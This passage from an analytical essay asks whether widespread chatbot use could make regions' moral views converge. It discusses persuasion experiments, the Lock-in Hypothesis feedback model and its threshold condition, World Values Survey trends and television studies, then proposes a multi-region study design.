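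The gap shrinks only if people further from the AI's position move more, as they did in the earlier calculation.

A result from Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that people who start further from the AI's position move more. AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people whose initial agreement was fairly low and 3.7 points among those whose initial agreement was fairly high. Some of this difference could be because people who already agree have less room to move. Participants also discussed one proposal at a time with an AI system that argued for it, so the result doesn't show what happens to differences between places when millions of people ask their own questions.

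### When the model learns from the people it advises

The effect could grow over many years because models also learn from people. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which a model learns what people believe, repeats it to them, and then learns from the beliefs it has strengthened.

In their mathematical model, one AI system and many users are trying to estimate the same unknown quantity:

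1. Each user regularly gets a new but imperfect piece of evidence.
2. The AI system combines all the users' current beliefs and tells everyone the result.
3. Each user treats that result as independent evidence, although it already contains the user's own earlier belief.

Users therefore count the same evidence again and again. Whether this does lasting damage depends on trust. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI system gives each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives the AI system's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as being as reliable as one's own. If N counts the AI system and all its users, they become permanently confident of a wrong answer when:

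(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

With 100 users and both weights at 0.2, the left side is 4. Each time a belief travels from the users to the AI system and back, the evidence for it seems four times as strong. After five trips it seems about a thousand times as strong, while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early beliefs outweigh anything the users learn later. With both weights at 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so the repeated evidence shrinks with each trip and the users find the right answer.

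Above this threshold, ten years of farm accounts from Norvale would change nobody's mind. That would harm local trials more than losing a few local majorities would, because nobody would copy even a successful trial.

Having millions of users does not necessarily make the condition easy to meet, because, as Qiu and colleagues note, people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If the AI system averages its users' views, giving each user a weight of 1 divided by the number of users, the formula reduces to λ₂ > 1, and lock-in happens only if people trust the AI system more than their own evidence. Real models also learn from sources such as official statistics, which can break the loop.

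Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with different opinions on four American controversies. Another copy summarised the group's opinions and presented them as expert advice. The group ended up near one extreme on every topic. But the researchers had told the simulated people how much to trust the adviser, and real people may be harder to sway.

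Their evidence from real users comes from 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models, held through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts were in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, as would be expected if the loop were real. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

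Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. It is also indirect, because it records what people bring up with a chatbot rather than what they believe. Two people who ask about abortion add no variety to the data, even if they hold opposite views.

### If every user had a different assistant

Personalised AI might seem to prevent places from becoming more alike in their moral views. An assistant that adapted to each person's values would influence people in different ways, so Norvale's vegetarians and the cattle farmers in the next province could both keep their views.

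Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula suggests that the small ones would form less easily. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so an echo chamber would form only if the user or the assistant trusted the other's belief more than their own. Personalisation could still preserve the differences that produce a pioneer while making it harder for anyone to learn from one, as could letting users choose their own defaults.

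### Television, the internet and the World Values Survey

People also expected earlier media to erase cultural differences. In the 1960s the Canadian writer Marshall McLuhan predicted that electronic media would turn the world into a "global village".

Countries' values moved further apart between 1981 and 2022, according to *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev's analysis of World Values Survey data from 76 countries. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, where rich Western countries moved away from the rest. This happened while satellite television, Hollywood films and the internet were spreading.

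That is a strong reason not to assume a shared technology produces shared values. It is less reassuring for local trials, because Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries close to each other had become more alike, and a pioneer has to differ from its neighbors. The survey also can't show how far apart countries' values would be if television had never existed.

Television has made some places more alike. The economists Robert Jensen and Emily Oster (2009) followed people in rural India as cable television reached some villages before others. Where it arrived, women reported more independence, and fewer of them said it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife. Most people would welcome these changes, but they also brought attitudes in the villages much closer to those in the cities.

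Chatbots may do more than television did to make places alike in their moral views. Most countries had their own broadcasters, in their own languages and under their own laws, whereas a few companies' chatbots now answer questions nearly everywhere. But chatbot users can ask for the best argument against what they have just been told, which television viewers couldn't do, and this could weaken the effect.

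### A study of places instead of people

None of the AI experiments described here measured whether jurisdictions became more alike. Sourati and colleagues also say that the field lacks studies that follow the effects of long-term AI use on how people think. Researchers could adapt Jensen and Oster's approach to compare places over several years:

1. Choose at least fifty regions and a set of contested moral questions on which they differ, such as euthanasia and eating meat.
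2. Collect answers from several surveys taken before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, then repeat the same questions every year or two.
3. Record how many people in each region use AI, and how the most popular systems answer the same questions.
4. Divide the regions into those where many people used AI early and those where few did until later.
5. Calculate how far apart the regional averages are within each group, and compare how that spread changes.

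Suppose the standard deviation between regions falls from 10 points to 8.4 among the early adopters, and from 10 to 9.4 among the late ones. The estimated effect of early AI use is:

(8.4 − 10) − (9.4 − 10) = −1.0

The late adopters show what would probably have happened anyway, so only the extra fall of one point counts as evidence about AI.

The hardest part of the study would be finding regions that adopted AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their values. Early adopters are likely to be richer and better educated, and their views might have been converging already, so the study needs several surveys from before 2022. Differences in internet access, or in how well the models worked in the local language, would be more useful than differences in enthusiasm for AI. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, but that was too short to have much effect on moral views.

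The surveys would have to be large and of equal size. With 30% support and 400 people surveyed per region, chance alone would typically put a region's average off by about 2.3 points. With 100 people, it would be off by about 4.6. Cutting the sample from 400 to 100 would therefore make the regions appear to move apart even if nobody had changed their mind.

It would help to include both questions on which the popular AI systems clearly favour one answer and questions on which they take no side. If AI is making regions more alike, their average views should move towards the systems' answers on the first kind of question and converge less on the second. If the regions converge equally on both, another shared cause is more likely.

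Even a careful study could underestimate the effect, because people in the late regions would still read articles and messages that people elsewhere had written with AI.
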